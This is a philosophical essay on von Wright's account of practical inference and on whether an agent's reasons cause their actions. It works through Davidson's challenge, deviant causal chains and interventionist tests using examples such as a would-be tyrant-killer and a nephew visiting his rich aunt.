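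Perhaps we can never verify an act without verifying some intention, or an intention without verifying some act. It does not follow that we cannot verify *this* act without verifying *this* intention. Similarly, we cannot verify that a woman is a mother without verifying that she has had a child, but we can often do so without finding out whether a particular boy is her son. To show that this intention did not cause this act, von Wright must establish that we cannot verify one of these two without verifying the other.

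Von Wright distinguishes between asking whether an explanation has the right form and asking which of several sets of premises is the correct one for a given act. His book explicitly leaves out the second question, which is usually the one that matters to a detective or a historian.

Cam reports a case, devised by M. C. Bradley, that goes further and separates an intention from its act. Suppose a man noted just one praiseworthy intention in his diary yesterday, and that he really formed every intention he records there. We can then verify that he had the praiseworthy intention he noted yesterday without knowing what he intended or whether he has done it.

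A defender of von Wright might ask how we know that the diary is reliable. Presumably we compared earlier entries with what the man went on to do, and if so, we relied on his other acts and on how we understood them. This is a good reply if von Wright is claiming only that evidence about intentions always involves some behaviour that we already take to be intentional. It does not show that the intention recorded in yesterday's entry depends on the act that would fulfil it.

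Cam also objects to the first half of the argument. Von Wright says that once we have verified suitable premises, they entail that the behaviour we observed was intentional under the description in the conclusion. But he also admits that the premises of a practical inference do not entail that the agent acts. It would not help von Wright to answer that he is assuming some behaviour has occurred and that the premises settle only how to describe it, because they don't settle that either. A man who means to open a door, and believes that he has to push it, may trip over the mat and push the door open as he falls against it. He has the right aim and the right belief, but he did not open the door intentionally.

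### Vicious circles and mutual support

Mackie argued that, on von Wright's account, we can never verify an intention or an act, because we would have to verify each before the other. Yet people do find out what others are doing and why, often without much trouble. So either the account is wrong, or the two verifications depend on each other less strictly than it suggests.

Taken by themselves, two statements can form a vicious circle. Suppose we infer that a man meant to let his friend in from the fact that he opened the door, and we infer that he opened it, rather than just leaned on it, from the fact that he meant to let his friend in. If this is all we have, we have no evidence for either statement.

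But we nearly always have more evidence than a single action. Suppose that the man telephoned his friend at noon, put out two cups at four, got up when the bell rang, and said "Come in" as the door opened. Each fact has other possible explanations. He might have telephoned about something else, and the second cup might have been for his wife. But an intention to let his friend in for tea would explain all of them. Someone who thinks he leaned on the door by accident has to explain separately why he crossed the room when the bell rang and why he said "Come in".

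We took these acts together, without verifying any one of them first, and any of them could still turn out to be something other than we thought. If the friend tells us that the man always falls over the mat on his way to the door, we may decide that he fell against the door this time too, and still believe that he meant to let his friend in. The support is mutual, but it still counts as evidence because each new piece of behaviour could have failed to fit.

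Cam doubts whether von Wright is entitled to say this. Von Wright remarks that we begin with factual behaviour and then put an "intentionalist interpretation" on it. If so, Cam argues, statements about what people intend are interpretations of bodily movements rather than empirical claims, and no observation or test could show whether they are true.

This seems too quick, since an interpretation can lead us to expect things that do not happen. If we think that the man intends to go to the theatre, we don't expect to find him at the cinema when the play begins. If we do find him there, we have to revise our account. We can say that he gave up the plan, that he mistook the time, or that his sister dragged him along, though we may need more evidence to choose between these. Martin goes further in *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding*, arguing that even the schema of practical inference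 is open to revision if our experience of people does not conform to it.

Observing more behaviour does not always lead to the truth, however. A man who pretends to drown for a film or a fraud may have left his clothes on the bank and told a friend to run for help, and all this extra evidence would fit the wrong explanation, that he is drowning. We can also replace one aim with another and still expect the same behaviour, as long as we change the agent's beliefs to match. More evidence does rule out some explanations.

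It is also unclear what makes the best story true. According to Maranhão, von Wright took an extreme view in the 1990s. He held that an explanation of an act is true if we can understand the act through it, and that nothing makes it true except the connection we make between the act and the reasons for it. He even said, admitting that he was exaggerating, that such explanations are neither true nor false. Georg Meggle, a German philosopher who debated the matter with him, thought this made the meaning of an act too subjective, whereas Wittgenstein had tied meaning to the shared practices of a community. The last versions of von Wright's theory also allow that one explanation can give us a better understanding than another. Maranhão thinks this idea overcomes the subjectivism and brings practical inference close to abduction, in which we infer the hypothesis that best explains what we have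 observed.

Comparing rival explanations is sensible, but it does not follow that an explanation is true because it is better than its rivals. Moilanen (1998), in *Interpreting the reasons for teachers' action and verifying the interpretations*, defined the truth of an interpretation as its correspondence with reality, which seems closer to what investigators want. When Maranhão's detective discovers that the suicide note is a forgery, he thinks he may have been wrong about whether the man jumped, which is more than preferring a new explanation to the old one. To think this, he only has to accept that an explanation can make excellent sense of all the evidence and still be false. He does not have to suppose that the man's intention was a hidden event in the man's mind.

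Hatziioannou proposes a more modest reading of von Wright's argument that avoids most of the objections. On this reading, the argument describes what counts as evidence for an intention, which is always more behaviour that we understand through other practical inferences. It does not prove that intentions cannot cause actions. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and another of von Wright's critics, called the tie between the premises and the conclusion "semi-entailment". In his reply, von Wright described this tie as partly a condition for making sense of the action and partly a condition for applying the concept of intention at all.

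The second condition matters more for checking intentions. If people often failed, for no discoverable reason, to do what they apparently intended, their behaviour would no longer be evidence of their intentions. We could not infer from a man's theatre ticket where he meant to spend the evening. Malcolm thought that we could no longer even apply the concept of intention to a person who behaved like this. But he said this only of failures that were more than extremely rare, so we could still use the concept if an occasional person intended to do something, was free to do it, and for no reason at all did not.

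## Whether someone can intend an act and, unhindered, not do it

Von Wright himself described such a failure in *Explanation and Understanding*. A man has resolved to kill a tyrant and believes he has to shoot him to do it. When the moment comes, he is ready but does not shoot. He has not forgotten his purpose. Doctors find no paralysis, and questioning reveals no change of mind or sudden fear.

The man isn't holding back on purpose either. Von Wright counted deliberate refraining as an act, so if the man were refraining, we could look for his aim, such as sparing a child who had wandered into the line of fire. As Hatziioannou points out, the example works only if the man does nothing relevant at all, which rules out refraining too.

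We can say that the man intended to shoot, knew what this required, was free to do it, and did not. If so, the premises of a practical inference can be true and its conclusion false, even with the exceptions for forgetting and prevention. Or we can say that he cannot really have intended to shoot, whatever the doctors found. This keeps the inference valid, but our only ground for denying the intention is that he did not act. Von Wright objected that we would then be using the validity of the inference as "a standard for interpreting the situation", which he thought nothing in logic forces us to do. If we can imagine the case, he argued, the conclusion does not follow necessarily from the premises, and insisting that it does "would be dogmatism".

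A lot depends on whether we can really imagine the tyrant story. Someone could write a story about a mathematician who finds the largest prime number, and it would seem coherent to readers who didn't know there is no such number. The doubtful part of the tyrant story is that the man still intends to shoot as he stands there.

It is puzzling that the would-be assassin doesn't shoot, because he has already made up his mind to. It would not be puzzling if he merely had a reason to shoot. People often neglect reasons, and it is normally up to them whether to act on the ones they have, as von Wright says in *Of Human Freedom* (1984).

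### Before the act and after it

Von Wright kept part of the logical tie between intention and act. He still held that a practical inference is conclusive when we use it to explain an act that has already happened, though not when we use it to predict one. He called this a necessity "conceived *ex post actu*", meaning after the act.

Hindsight removes doubts, as it did for the traveller's friend once the seat was booked, by changing what we know. Malcolm objected that the act's having occurred cannot change the logic of the inference. If we add "she booked a seat" to the premises, the conclusion follows trivially, whatever the other premises are. If we don't add it, the argument is the same as before the booking. Martin (1976), in *Explanation and understanding in history*, likewise objected that the premises either entail the conclusion or don't, whether or not we stipulate that the act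 has taken place.

Cam also points out that a true conclusion does not make an argument valid. "The tyrant was cruel, so Helsinki is in Finland" is a bad argument, even though its conclusion is true and its premise presumably is too.

These objections seem decisive. The premises also don't settle what act a piece of behaviour was, as we saw with the man who means to open a door and then trips and falls against it. Von Wright may have meant that they do, once there is behaviour to interpret, but in his reply to Malcolm he conceded that the idea of an inference that is conclusive only after the act "is obscure".

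Von Wright also came to describe predictions in a way that is hard to reconcile with the tyrant story. In a 1980 work that Hatziioannou quotes, he says that the only uncertainty in such a prediction is whether the agent's intention and belief will last until the time for acting. We could therefore say we are predicting that the agent will not change his mind, rather than that he will act. But the would-be assassin did not act, even though he had not changed his mind. If he is possible, a prediction that someone will act can also fail because the agent remains resolved but does nothing.

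Von Wright returned to the question in his 1984 lectures. Suppose an agent has decided to do something and does not reverse the decision, has the ability and opportunity to do it, and nothing gets in the way. Von Wright argues that it is then logically necessary that the agent does it, if one is prepared to attribute every conceivable failure to interference or a change of mind. He adds that the necessity is only relative to the assumptions of the case, each of which might have been false.

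Schumann (2014), in *Practical reasoning as normative reasoning*, cites the 1984 lectures as evidence that von Wright changed his mind about the tyrant case. This seems to overstate what von Wright says there. His "yes" depends on a policy for describing failures. He explains what follows if we accept that policy, but does not say that we have to. In 1971 he had called it dogmatic to insist on much the same policy.

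### Rare failures and common ones

Malcolm's own view allows for a man like the would-be assassin, as long as such failures are "extremely rare". He argues that we ascribe an intention to someone only if we expect him to act on it. We can still expect this of someone who occasionally and inexplicably fails to act, but if he failed often, we would have no basis for expecting it or for speaking of his intentions.

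This is what Malcolm meant by "semi-entailment". The tie is weaker than entailment because the premises can be true and the agent still not act. But it is stronger than an ordinary regularity, such as people usually being tired the day after they stay up late. If someone were never tired after a late night, we would still know what it meant to say that he had stayed up late. But if we were told that someone hardly ever does what he intends, although nothing stops him and he never changes his mind, it would be unclear what "intends" meant.

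Von Wright's account of ability has a similar structure. We say that a man can jump across a ditch if he normally succeeds when he sets himself to do it. One failure doesn't show that he can't, but if he fails nearly every time, it would be odd to insist that he can and is just unlucky.

The comparison also raises a difficulty for Malcolm. When the man keeps falling into the ditch, we conclude only that he can't jump ditches, whereas Malcolm's conclusion is about the whole person. Imagine a woman who reliably does what she intends, except that every Monday she says she will ring the dentist that day, and she never does. It would be sensible to stop treating what she says on Mondays as evidence that she will ring the dentist, but absurd to deny that she has intentions. So the limit on failures probably has to apply to particular kinds of action as well as to people.

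Malcolm's limit, "extremely rare", is also imprecise. Von Wright discusses the reverse case, in which people act for no reason. This happens now and then, and nobody doubts that what they do is an action. But if someone often does certain things without deliberating and cannot connect them with any reason afterwards, von Wright asks whether the person is responsible for them, and whether we should class them as reflexes instead of actions. He thinks we should not force a clear-cut answer, and the same advice seems right for Malcolm's limit.

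Actions done for no reason also make the tyrant story easier to believe. If people sometimes do things for no reason, perhaps they can also leave things undone for no reason. But the woman who goes left around the square, when she could equally well have gone right, is not acting against any aim of hers, whereas the would-be assassin fails to do the one thing he came to do. We can therefore accept that no reason explains her going left and still find his inaction baffling.

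### Schumann's case against the would-be assassin

Schumann holds that people with a real intention act on it when they have the opportunity. He defines "opportunity" broadly. The agent must have the necessary skills and remember what he meant to do, the time for doing it must have come, and nothing physical or psychological may stand in his way. If all this is true of a man with a gun and he does not shoot, then on Schumann's view he does not intend to shoot. Schumann denies that this is dogmatic, because he takes it to be part of what the word "intention" means.

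He gives the example of Peter, who says he wants to travel to Jamaica but never goes, although he is free to. We would not believe Peter. But this example supports Malcolm at least as well as it supports Schumann. Peter has passed up many opportunities, whereas the would-be assassin has failed only once. The example is also about wanting, and people can want to do something for years without deciding to do it.

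Schumann's more general argument builds on the work of the philosopher R. M. Hare. He treats a practical inference as a series of instructions and beliefs that the agent accepts: kill the tyrant; you won't kill him unless you shoot; so shoot. Someone who accepts the first two has to accept the third to be consistent. Schumann says this "has to" is normative, meaning that the agent should accept the third but may in fact fail to.

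But an argument about what the agent should do does not show that the tyrant case is impossible. If a man promises to return a book and then keeps the book, he has broken his promise, but he did make one. Similarly, someone might commit himself to shooting a tyrant and then not do it. To rule this out, Schumann makes a stronger claim, that being sincerely committed to doing something just means doing it when one has the opportunity. On this view, an agent who accepts the premises and does not act was only paying lip service to them. Schumann concludes that weakness of will does not exist and that people are either sincere or insincere.

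This is difficult to accept. Suppose that the would-be assassin has spent a year planning the attack and has risked his life to get near the tyrant. A second man has made the same preparations, but guards seize him just before he can fire. Schumann can still say that the second man intended to shoot, because he thinks intention depends on whether an agent would act if he had the opportunity. But up to that moment, we had the same evidence that each man was sincere. It would be strange if the first man's standing still for a few seconds showed that he had been insincere all year.

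Schumann could reply that the first man was sincere for most of the year and dropped his intention at the last moment. That is more plausible, and most people would suspect it. But von Wright would ask what this change of mind consisted of, apart from the man's not firing. If there is no answer, Schumann has only redescribed the man's failure to fire.

Schumann's view is still partly right. If the man told us "I still intended to shoot him, and nothing stopped me", we would ask why he didn't and expect an answer. If he had none, we might think he was hiding something or did not understand himself. Malcolm can explain this reaction too, since on his view we expect people to do what they intend. He doesn't have to claim that the man has contradicted himself, which seems to be an advantage.

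### What a failure to act is evidence of

Schumann and Malcolm disagree about how much a single failure to act shows. Schumann holds that if a man has an opportunity in the full sense and does not act, he did not have the intention when the moment came, however much evidence there was that he did. Malcolm treats the failure as strong evidence against the intention, but thinks other evidence might outweigh it.

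Suppose the man's preparations make it ten thousand to one that he still intends to shoot when the tyrant appears, and that people who intend to do something and are free to do it inexplicably fail once in a thousand times. A man who no longer intends to shoot will certainly not shoot deliberately. If we then see him fail to shoot, the odds that he intended to at that moment fall to about ten to one. On Schumann's view, people with the intention and the opportunity never fail, so the same observation reduces the odds to zero.

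We could not settle the dispute by measuring how often such failures happen. To count a failure as inexplicable, we would first have to decide that the person still had the intention, and Schumann would deny that in each case.

In practice, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because investigators never know that an agent had the opportunity in Schumann's sense. Von Wright could stipulate that nothing hindered the man, but a real investigator would have to consider that he might have frozen for a second, thought that the safety catch was on, or lost his resolve and then recovered it before anybody questioned him. All of these fit a man standing still with a gun, and none need leave a trace. We can therefore always keep the rule that people do what they intend unless something stops them. We can suppose that there was a hindrance we haven't found, which lets us still say that he intended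 to shoot, or we can suppose that he changed his mind.

We also can't tell whether someone intended to act just by finding an obstacle. Von Wright says an obstacle prevents someone from acting only if he would have acted without it. If the man's gun had jammed after he had decided not to fire, the jam would not have prevented him from shooting. So we need to know what he intended before we can say that anything prevented him.

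We can do more to check whether fear or some other state of mind stopped the would-be assassin. Von Wright considers someone who gives away a secret under torture, and asks whether he could have kept it. If he has withstood equal or greater pain before, we will probably say that he could. If he is known to endure pain badly, we may judge differently, though we might also compare him with other people who held out. Sometimes the facts do not allow an answer. We could investigate the would-be assassin in the same way. If he has often fired calmly when his life was in danger, he is less likely to have frozen this time.

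A specific explanation also predicts other behaviour that we can check for. If the man froze, he may well try again. If he thought the gun was empty, he will probably check it as soon as he can. But an explanation that says only that he must have changed his mind, without saying when or why, predicts nothing beyond the failure it was meant to explain.

Now suppose the man goes back with his gun on five more days, and each time he stands there and does nothing. He may still have lost his resolve on all six occasions and recovered it in between, and we could not rule this out by watching him stand there. But we would have very little reason to expect him to shoot on the seventh.

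## Whether the reason someone acted on is a cause of the act

The would-be assassin had a reason to act and did nothing. More often, people do act and have several reasons to, and it is unclear which they acted on. Suppose a man visits his aunt on Sunday. He loves her and knows that she is lonely. She is also rich and about to rewrite her will, and he would like to inherit her house. We can write out two practical inferences for him. In one he aims to keep her company, in the other he aims to get the house, and in both he believes that he must visit her. All these premises are true, and he makes the visit. Yet he may have gone purely out of love, even though he did hope to get the house.

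Someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Davidson's argument in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), depends on this possibility. When we say that a man visited his aunt *because* he loves her, we say more than that he loves her and visited her. Davidson's view was that we also say the love caused the visit. Philosophers who reject this view have to explain the difference in some other way, a demand known as Davidson's challenge. Hempel had already pressed Dray on much the same point, but Hempel thought that an explanation needed a general law to meet it, and Davidson did not.

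Davidson used "reason" to mean an attitude in favour of actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. This is looser than von Wright's schema, which requires the agent to think the action necessary. We can know an agent's intention without fully knowing the reason. If we know that James goes to church to please his mother, we know his intention, but not whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty. The nephew who goes to keep his aunt company might also be going out of affection, or because he thinks nephews should.

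*Reasons, actions, and the will* describes a consensus among Davidson's contemporaries in 1963 that reasons could not be causes of anything, and gives his essay of that year most of the credit for overturning it.

### Melden's argument

One of the main supports for that consensus was the logical connection argument. Von Wright's version was about verifying intentions, whereas an earlier version by the philosopher A. I. Melden was about describing them. Melden started from Hume's requirement that a cause and its effect be distinct. On Cam's reading, he took this to mean that we must be able to describe the cause without mentioning the effect. We can do this for a spark and an explosion, but not for the nephew's intention to visit his aunt, because the visit is what makes it this intention and not an intention to go fishing. Melden concluded that an intention does not cause the act that fulfils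 it. Botting (2017), in *The Logic of Intending and Predicting*, reports Melden's objection that if all we can say about an intention to run is that it has the power to produce running, then someone who explains running by it is saying only that the cause of running caused running.

Melden found a weak link between intention and act, which is that we identify an intention by the act that would fulfil it. A strong link would mean that anyone who has the intention performs the act. According to Schumann, Frederick Stoutland objected that the weak link does not imply the strong one. If snow blocks the road on Sunday, the nephew still intended to visit his aunt, and we still identify his intention by the visit, even though it never took place. Since the intention can exist without the visit, it seems distinct enough from the visit to be one of its causes. The strong link would threaten the causal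 view more, but von Wright denied it when he described the man who fails to shoot the tyrant.

Stoutland (1970) concluded that no version of the argument shows the causal view to be inconsistent. He still thought the view was wrong, because he believed that intentions are directed at ends and so their link with actions is more than accidental. Even if he was right, such a link doesn't help answer Davidson's challenge. The nephew's wish to keep his aunt company and his wish for her house both fit the visit, whichever he acted on.

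Davidson replied to Melden that causes and effects are events in the world, which stay the same however we describe them, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions. If we call whatever caused a fire "the cause of the fire", it is true by logic alone that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the event we are describing still caused it. Raatikainen gives the example of sunstroke, which by definition comes from too much sun and is still caused by it.

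This seems to defeat Melden's argument, though one might still object that explanations of this sort tell us very little. If we are told that sugar dissolved in water because it is soluble, we learn almost nothing, since dissolving is the only test of solubility. Davidson answered that we can recognise a desire in other ways than by the acts it explains, such as by the feelings that express it. The nephew's love also shows in how he talks about his aunt and how he worries when she is ill. So being told that he went out of love tells us more than that he was inclined to go.

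Botting discusses another objection, from Daveney. If intentions and acts were linked only by cause and effect, it should be possible to fulfil an intention to take a bath by catching a bus. Botting answers that intentions and acts are related in two ways. What the person intends is logically related to a kind of act, so only taking a bath could fulfil an intention to take a bath. Having that intention on a particular evening may also cause a particular act, which may well be catching the bus home.

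The American philosopher John Searle went further and argued that the causal relation depends on the logical one. He compared an intention to the blueprint of a house, which causes the house to turn out as it does by representing it. Botting objects that a blueprint in invisible ink would represent the house equally well but cause nothing, because the builders could not see what to do. The objection suggests that if the nephew went purely out of love, his wish for the house was like the invisible blueprint and did not cause him to go.

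Schumann objects instead that reasons are usually facts, not states of mind. When a man runs off the street because a truck is coming, his reason is the truck, not his belief that it is coming. Reasons can also lie in the future, like an exhibition someone is going to London to see, and a cause cannot come after its effect. These are fair points about the word "reason", but they do not seem to undermine Davidson's causal view, which is about the agent's beliefs and wishes, whatever we call his reason. If the aunt had been lonely and her nephew had not known it, her loneliness would not have brought him to her door. If he had wrongly believed that she was lonely, he might have come anyway.

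### Causes without known laws

The nephew has loved his aunt for thirty years, so his love does not explain why he set out at two o'clock last Sunday. Melden asked those who believed in mental causes to identify an event that occurs whenever someone performs a certain kind of act, such as a driver raising an arm to signal a turn. Davidson admitted that there is no such event, but pointed out that no one kind of event occurs whenever a bridge collapses either. A defect that has been there for years can cause a bridge to collapse when something else sets off the collapse. Similarly, the driver signals when he notices his turn coming up, and the nephew may have set out when he noticed the time.

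Davidson agreed with von Wright that no strict laws connect reasons with actions, but thought that reasons could still be causes. We can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Davidson held that when one event causes another, some strict law covers them, but the law may describe them in different terms from the ones we use. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the law that covers the nephew's setting out might be stated only in terms of his neurons.

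A problem with this answer is that if the law is only about neurons, it is unclear what difference it makes that one of the states was love and the other greed. Hatziioannou questions whether Davidson can show that reasons are causally relevant at all, and concludes that calling them causes adds nothing to an explanation that already gives the agent's reasons.

In *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding*, by contrast, Martin argues that von Wright's schema is itself a causal principle, and that it has the character of a law although it is not a general law, because experience could lead us to revise it. If so, von Wright was relying on causes whenever he explained an act by an aim and a belief. Martin also requires an intelligible connection between the particular aim, the belief and the act. This would rule out some explanations, but neither of the ones we have for the nephew,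 since it is intelligible that a man would visit his aunt out of love or for a house.

### When a reason causes the act in the wrong way

Davidson himself found a more serious problem for the causal view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his hands slip and the other man falls. His desire and belief would make sense of his letting go, and they caused him to do it, but he did not let go for that reason, or intentionally at all.

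Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. For example, the nephew might be driving to a football match, so absorbed in thinking about how visiting his aunt might help him get her house that he misses his exit and ends up in her street. His wish for the house and his belief about visiting caused him to end up there, but he did not go there in order to get the house.

Sometimes the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the killing is intentional only if events roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. The man meant to kill the victim with a bullet, so the killing fails this condition. Davidson was unsure whether the condition dealt with every such case, and he was certain that it did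 not help with the climber, who has no plan for events to depart from.

Requiring that the climber's thought first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, because this new desire might be what unnerves him. Davidson wanted to say that the desire and belief must cause the act in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. In the introduction to his collected essays, he admitted that this contradicted a 1963 footnote in which he had looked forward to a full statement of what makes an act intentional.

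Schumann counts the lack of any convincing solution against the causal view. But the climber example does not show that reasons are not causes. Davidson continued to think that they are, and gave up only the hope of defining intentional action in causal terms. The example does show that he had not completely met his own challenge, which was to explain what turns "he did it and he had a reason" into "he did it for that reason". His answer was that the reason caused the act. The climber's reason caused him to let go, but he did not let go in order to be rid of the weight.

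### Answers that do without causes

Kietzmann (2022) argues in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* that Anscombe and von Wright offer better ways to distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons they had.

Anscombe thought that people normally know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves or inferring it from evidence. She called this practical knowledge. Kietzmann suggests that the reason someone acts on is the one included in this knowledge. If we stopped the nephew on the road and asked where he was going, he could tell us at once that he was going to keep his aunt company, without working it out from the direction of the car. On this view, knowing what he is up to is part of what makes his driving a visit to a lonely aunt, so his answer is more than a clue to some further fact about what moved him.

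But people can deceive themselves about their motives. Kietzmann describes Adrian, who gives money to a friend in difficulties and believes he is doing it to help her, when his real motive is to appear generous. The nephew may be like Adrian. Davidson mentioned a similar case in 1963, of someone who has two motives for poisoning a man called Charles, to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and who may be wrong about which one made him do it. Davidson can say that such a person is wrong about which motive caused the act. On Anscombe's view it is harder to say what the mistake is, because the person's real motive plays no part in what he takes himself to be doing.

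In his 1984 lectures, von Wright distinguished the reasons that exist for an agent from the efficacious ones, which are those he acts on. Suppose a man declines an invitation to a party, saying that he has another engagement. The excuse is valid, but he is also shy, expects to be bored, and is afraid of meeting someone he dislikes. All of these are reasons not to go, and the engagement may have played no part in his decision. Von Wright held that the efficacious reasons are the ones we use to explain the act, an answer he expected people to find shocking. This leads to the view, which he still held in the 1990s, that no further fact makes such an explanation true.

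Even so, someone who doubts the nephew's account can point to his character and his past. Perhaps he has never visited a relative who had nothing to leave. The doubter can also predict, for example, that the visits will stop once the aunt has signed her will. If they do, this supports the less flattering explanation. Schumann, who also rejects the causal view, recommends the same method when a man says he joined the army out of patriotism and we suspect he did it for the pay. We ask how he has behaved in comparable situations and watch what he does when he next has to choose between his country and money. Neither philosopher thinks we need to examine anyone's brain.

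For von Wright, the aim of all this is agreement, preferably including the agent's. If the nephew finally admits that he went for the house, von Wright would say that he has connected his wish and his visit in a new way, not that he has discovered a connection that was there all along. The new account is better because it fits more of his life. Von Wright also thought that a person's motives can be confused in themselves, not just hard for others to make out. There may therefore be no answer to whether the nephew went for love or for money.

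But an explanation can be false even if everyone agrees on it, or if it fits all the evidence. If the nephew's family agreed that he visited his aunt out of love, but he never visited her again after she lost her fortune, they would probably say they had been wrong about last Sunday. Von Wright himself held that the selfish explanation is acceptable only if the man already had some selfish expectation when he acted, even if he pushed the thought aside.

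Kietzmann defends von Wright by arguing that, when we decide why someone acted, we look for the account that makes the best sense of him, and causes are not among our criteria. He thinks that even in Davidson's method of interpreting people, we first pick out the most reasonable explanation and only then call it the cause. This may be a fair description of Davidson's method, but our criteria for a claim need not be what makes it true, as Speaks said about electrons and the blips on an instrument. Our criteria probably also have something to do with causes. When we ask whether the nephew visited his aunt before she was rich, we compare what he does when there is money to be had with what he does when there is none. An engineer makes the same kind of comparison to find out whether the cold caused a pipe to burst.

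Another problem is that nerve impulses make the nephew's hands turn the steering wheel, and it would be an odd coincidence if they always did this just when he had a reason to turn it. Von Wright answered that a person's nervous system develops as he learns to understand words, promises and customs, so that it comes to respond to the things that give him reasons. He used the nerve impulses to explain the movement of the hands and the reasons to explain the act. Hatziioannou thinks this doesn't solve the problem.

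Von Wright imagined that we secretly give a man an injection that will make his arm rise, and it rises just as he is reaching for a book. He said that we have manipulated the man's body but not the man, and that we could manipulate *him* only by influencing his reasons. He also said that we can change what people do by correcting their beliefs about means and ends. This is hard to reconcile with his denial that reasons are causes. In *Explanation and Understanding*, he had proposed that one thing is the cause of another if we could bring about the second by doing the first, or prevent the second by suppressing the first. By that standard, if we can change what someone does by changing a belief, the belief looks very much like a cause.

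### Changing the reason to see whether the act changes

Raatikainen notes that von Wright's proposal is an ancestor of the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward did most to develop. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened had someone or something intervened to remove the first. By this test the falling barometer does not cause the storm, because holding its needle up would not prevent the storm. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, so the account can apply to distant stars and to the past.

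Raatikainen argues that a person's reason for an act can be a cause of it, and gives the example of a king who declares war because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that a neighbouring country is planning to invade. If the king had not believed this, he would not have declared war, so the belief was a cause of the declaration. We can conclude this without a law that says what kings do when they fear invasion, though Raatikainen allows that laws or regularities of some other kind may underlie the claim about what the king would have done.

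If the nephew would have stayed at home on Sunday after learning on Saturday that his aunt had never owned the house, then his hope of inheriting it was a cause of the visit. We have to choose the intervention carefully. If he had learned instead that she had left the house to a charity, he might have stayed away because he felt hurt, which would not show that he had been visiting her for the house.

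Raatikainen also reports a growing view that causal claims compare what happened with some alternative, even if we don't mention it. On this view, both of the nephew's reasons could be causes. His love may explain why he visited his aunt instead of never seeing her, and the new will may explain why he went last Sunday instead of waiting until Christmas. Someone who insists that only one of them was the cause may not have said which alternative they have in mind.

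The hardest case for this account is one in which either reason would have been enough. Von Wright called such acts overdetermined. The nephew would still go out of love if he had no hope of the house, and he would still go for the house if he felt no love. The simple test then implies that neither reason was a cause, which can't be right. Raatikainen acknowledges that simple accounts of this kind have trouble with cases where a second cause is in reserve, but says that the interventionist version avoids many of the problems.

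One obvious repair is to ask whether the love would make a difference if the nephew had no hope of the house. It would, so the love counts as a cause after all. But the hope of the house would also make a difference if he didn't love her. The test therefore shows that either reason could have brought him there, but not which one did, which is what Davidson's challenge was to explain. The nephew may have set out from affection, without thinking of the house, even though he would have come for the house if he had loved her less.

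In a case like this, the details of the visit may help. Suppose he brought her favourite cake and stayed to mend a lamp, and would have done neither if he had come only for the house. Then his love affected how the visit went, though not whether it happened. If he also steered the conversation towards her lawyer, his hope of getting the house probably affected the visit too.

The climber also passes the simple test, since he would not have let go if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight. So an intervention can show that a desire made a difference without showing that the agent acted in order to satisfy it. We can learn more by asking what the agent would have done if he had held different beliefs about the means. Suppose the aunt had moved across town and her nephew knew it. A nephew on his way to visit her would have driven to the new address, but one daydreaming on his way to the football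 match would still have missed the same exit. Similarly, if the climber had believed that he could get rid of the weight only by cutting the rope, his nerves might still have loosened his hands, but they would not have made him reach for a knife. We can sometimes check this, though it does not amount to the definition that Davidson despaired of giving.

Researchers can rerun an AI agent with one feature of its situation changed, but they can't rerun the nephew's visit to his aunt last Sunday. We have to rely on his behaviour on other Sundays, when his feelings may have been different. If he visited her every week before she had any money, that is good evidence that love used to be enough to make him visit, but weaker evidence about why he visits now.

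Now suppose the aunt dies on Monday, still rich, and leaves him the house. He says without hesitation that he went to see her because she was lonely. His family believes him, and nothing in his past counts against it. Von Wright would regard the case as decided. On Davidson's and Raatikainen's views, everyone, including the nephew, could still be mistaken. This seems to be the better view, because the nephew might still wonder whether he would have gone if she had been poor, and remembering that his family agreed with him would not settle the question. He would learn more by considering how often he visits his other aunt, who is just as lonely but has no money.

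## Why the same behaviour fits many pairs of aims and beliefs

The nephew's family knew what he believed and wondered only which of his wishes had led him to visit his aunt. Often we know neither what someone wants nor what she believes, and have to work out both from the same behaviour.

Suppose a woman driving home from work takes the longer of two roads. She may be in a hurry and think that a flood has closed the short road. She may have plenty of time and like the view of the lake from the long one. Or she may owe money to a man who lives on the short road and not want him to see her. Each explanation combines an aim with a belief, and each makes the long road a sensible choice. But not every combination explains her choice. If she were in a hurry and thought the short road was open, she would have no reason to take the long one.

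Hempel argued that behaviour can test claims about aims and beliefs only "in suitable pairs". In his example, if Henry believes that the streets are slushy, we might expect him to put on his galoshes, but only if he also wants to go out, wants to keep his feet dry, thinks that galoshes will do this, and isn't in too much of a hurry. Similarly, if Henry wants a drink of water, he will accept the glass we offer him only if he believes that it contains drinking water. If he refuses it, he may not be thirsty, or he may think it is gin.

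Some simple arithmetic shows how much the driver's choice leaves open. Suppose the long road takes 30 minutes. The short road takes 20 minutes if it is open, and 60 if it is closed and she has to turn back. Let *p* be the probability she gives to its being closed, and let *v* be the number of extra minutes she would drive for the sake of the view. (We can leave her creditor out for now.) On average, the short road costs her 20 + 40*p* minutes, and the long road costs her the equivalent of 30 − *v*. If she takes the road that costs her less, then her taking the long road implies that

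*v* + 40*p* > 10.

This is one inequality with two unknowns. It holds if she doesn't care about the view and thinks there is a 30% chance that the road is closed. It also holds if she is sure the road is open and would drive an extra 12 minutes to see the lake. And it holds if she thinks there is a 5% chance of a closure and would drive an extra 9 minutes for the view, though neither would be enough alone.

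If she takes the long road every day for a year, and nothing else changes, we learn nothing more about *p* or *v*. We need a day when one of them is different. Suppose she hears on the radio that the short road is open, believes it, and takes the short road. Since *p* is now zero, *v* must be less than 10. If she liked the view just as much on the earlier days, she must have thought then that the short road might be closed. We can now distinguish her belief from her aim, but only by assuming that she believed the radio and that her tastes had not changed.

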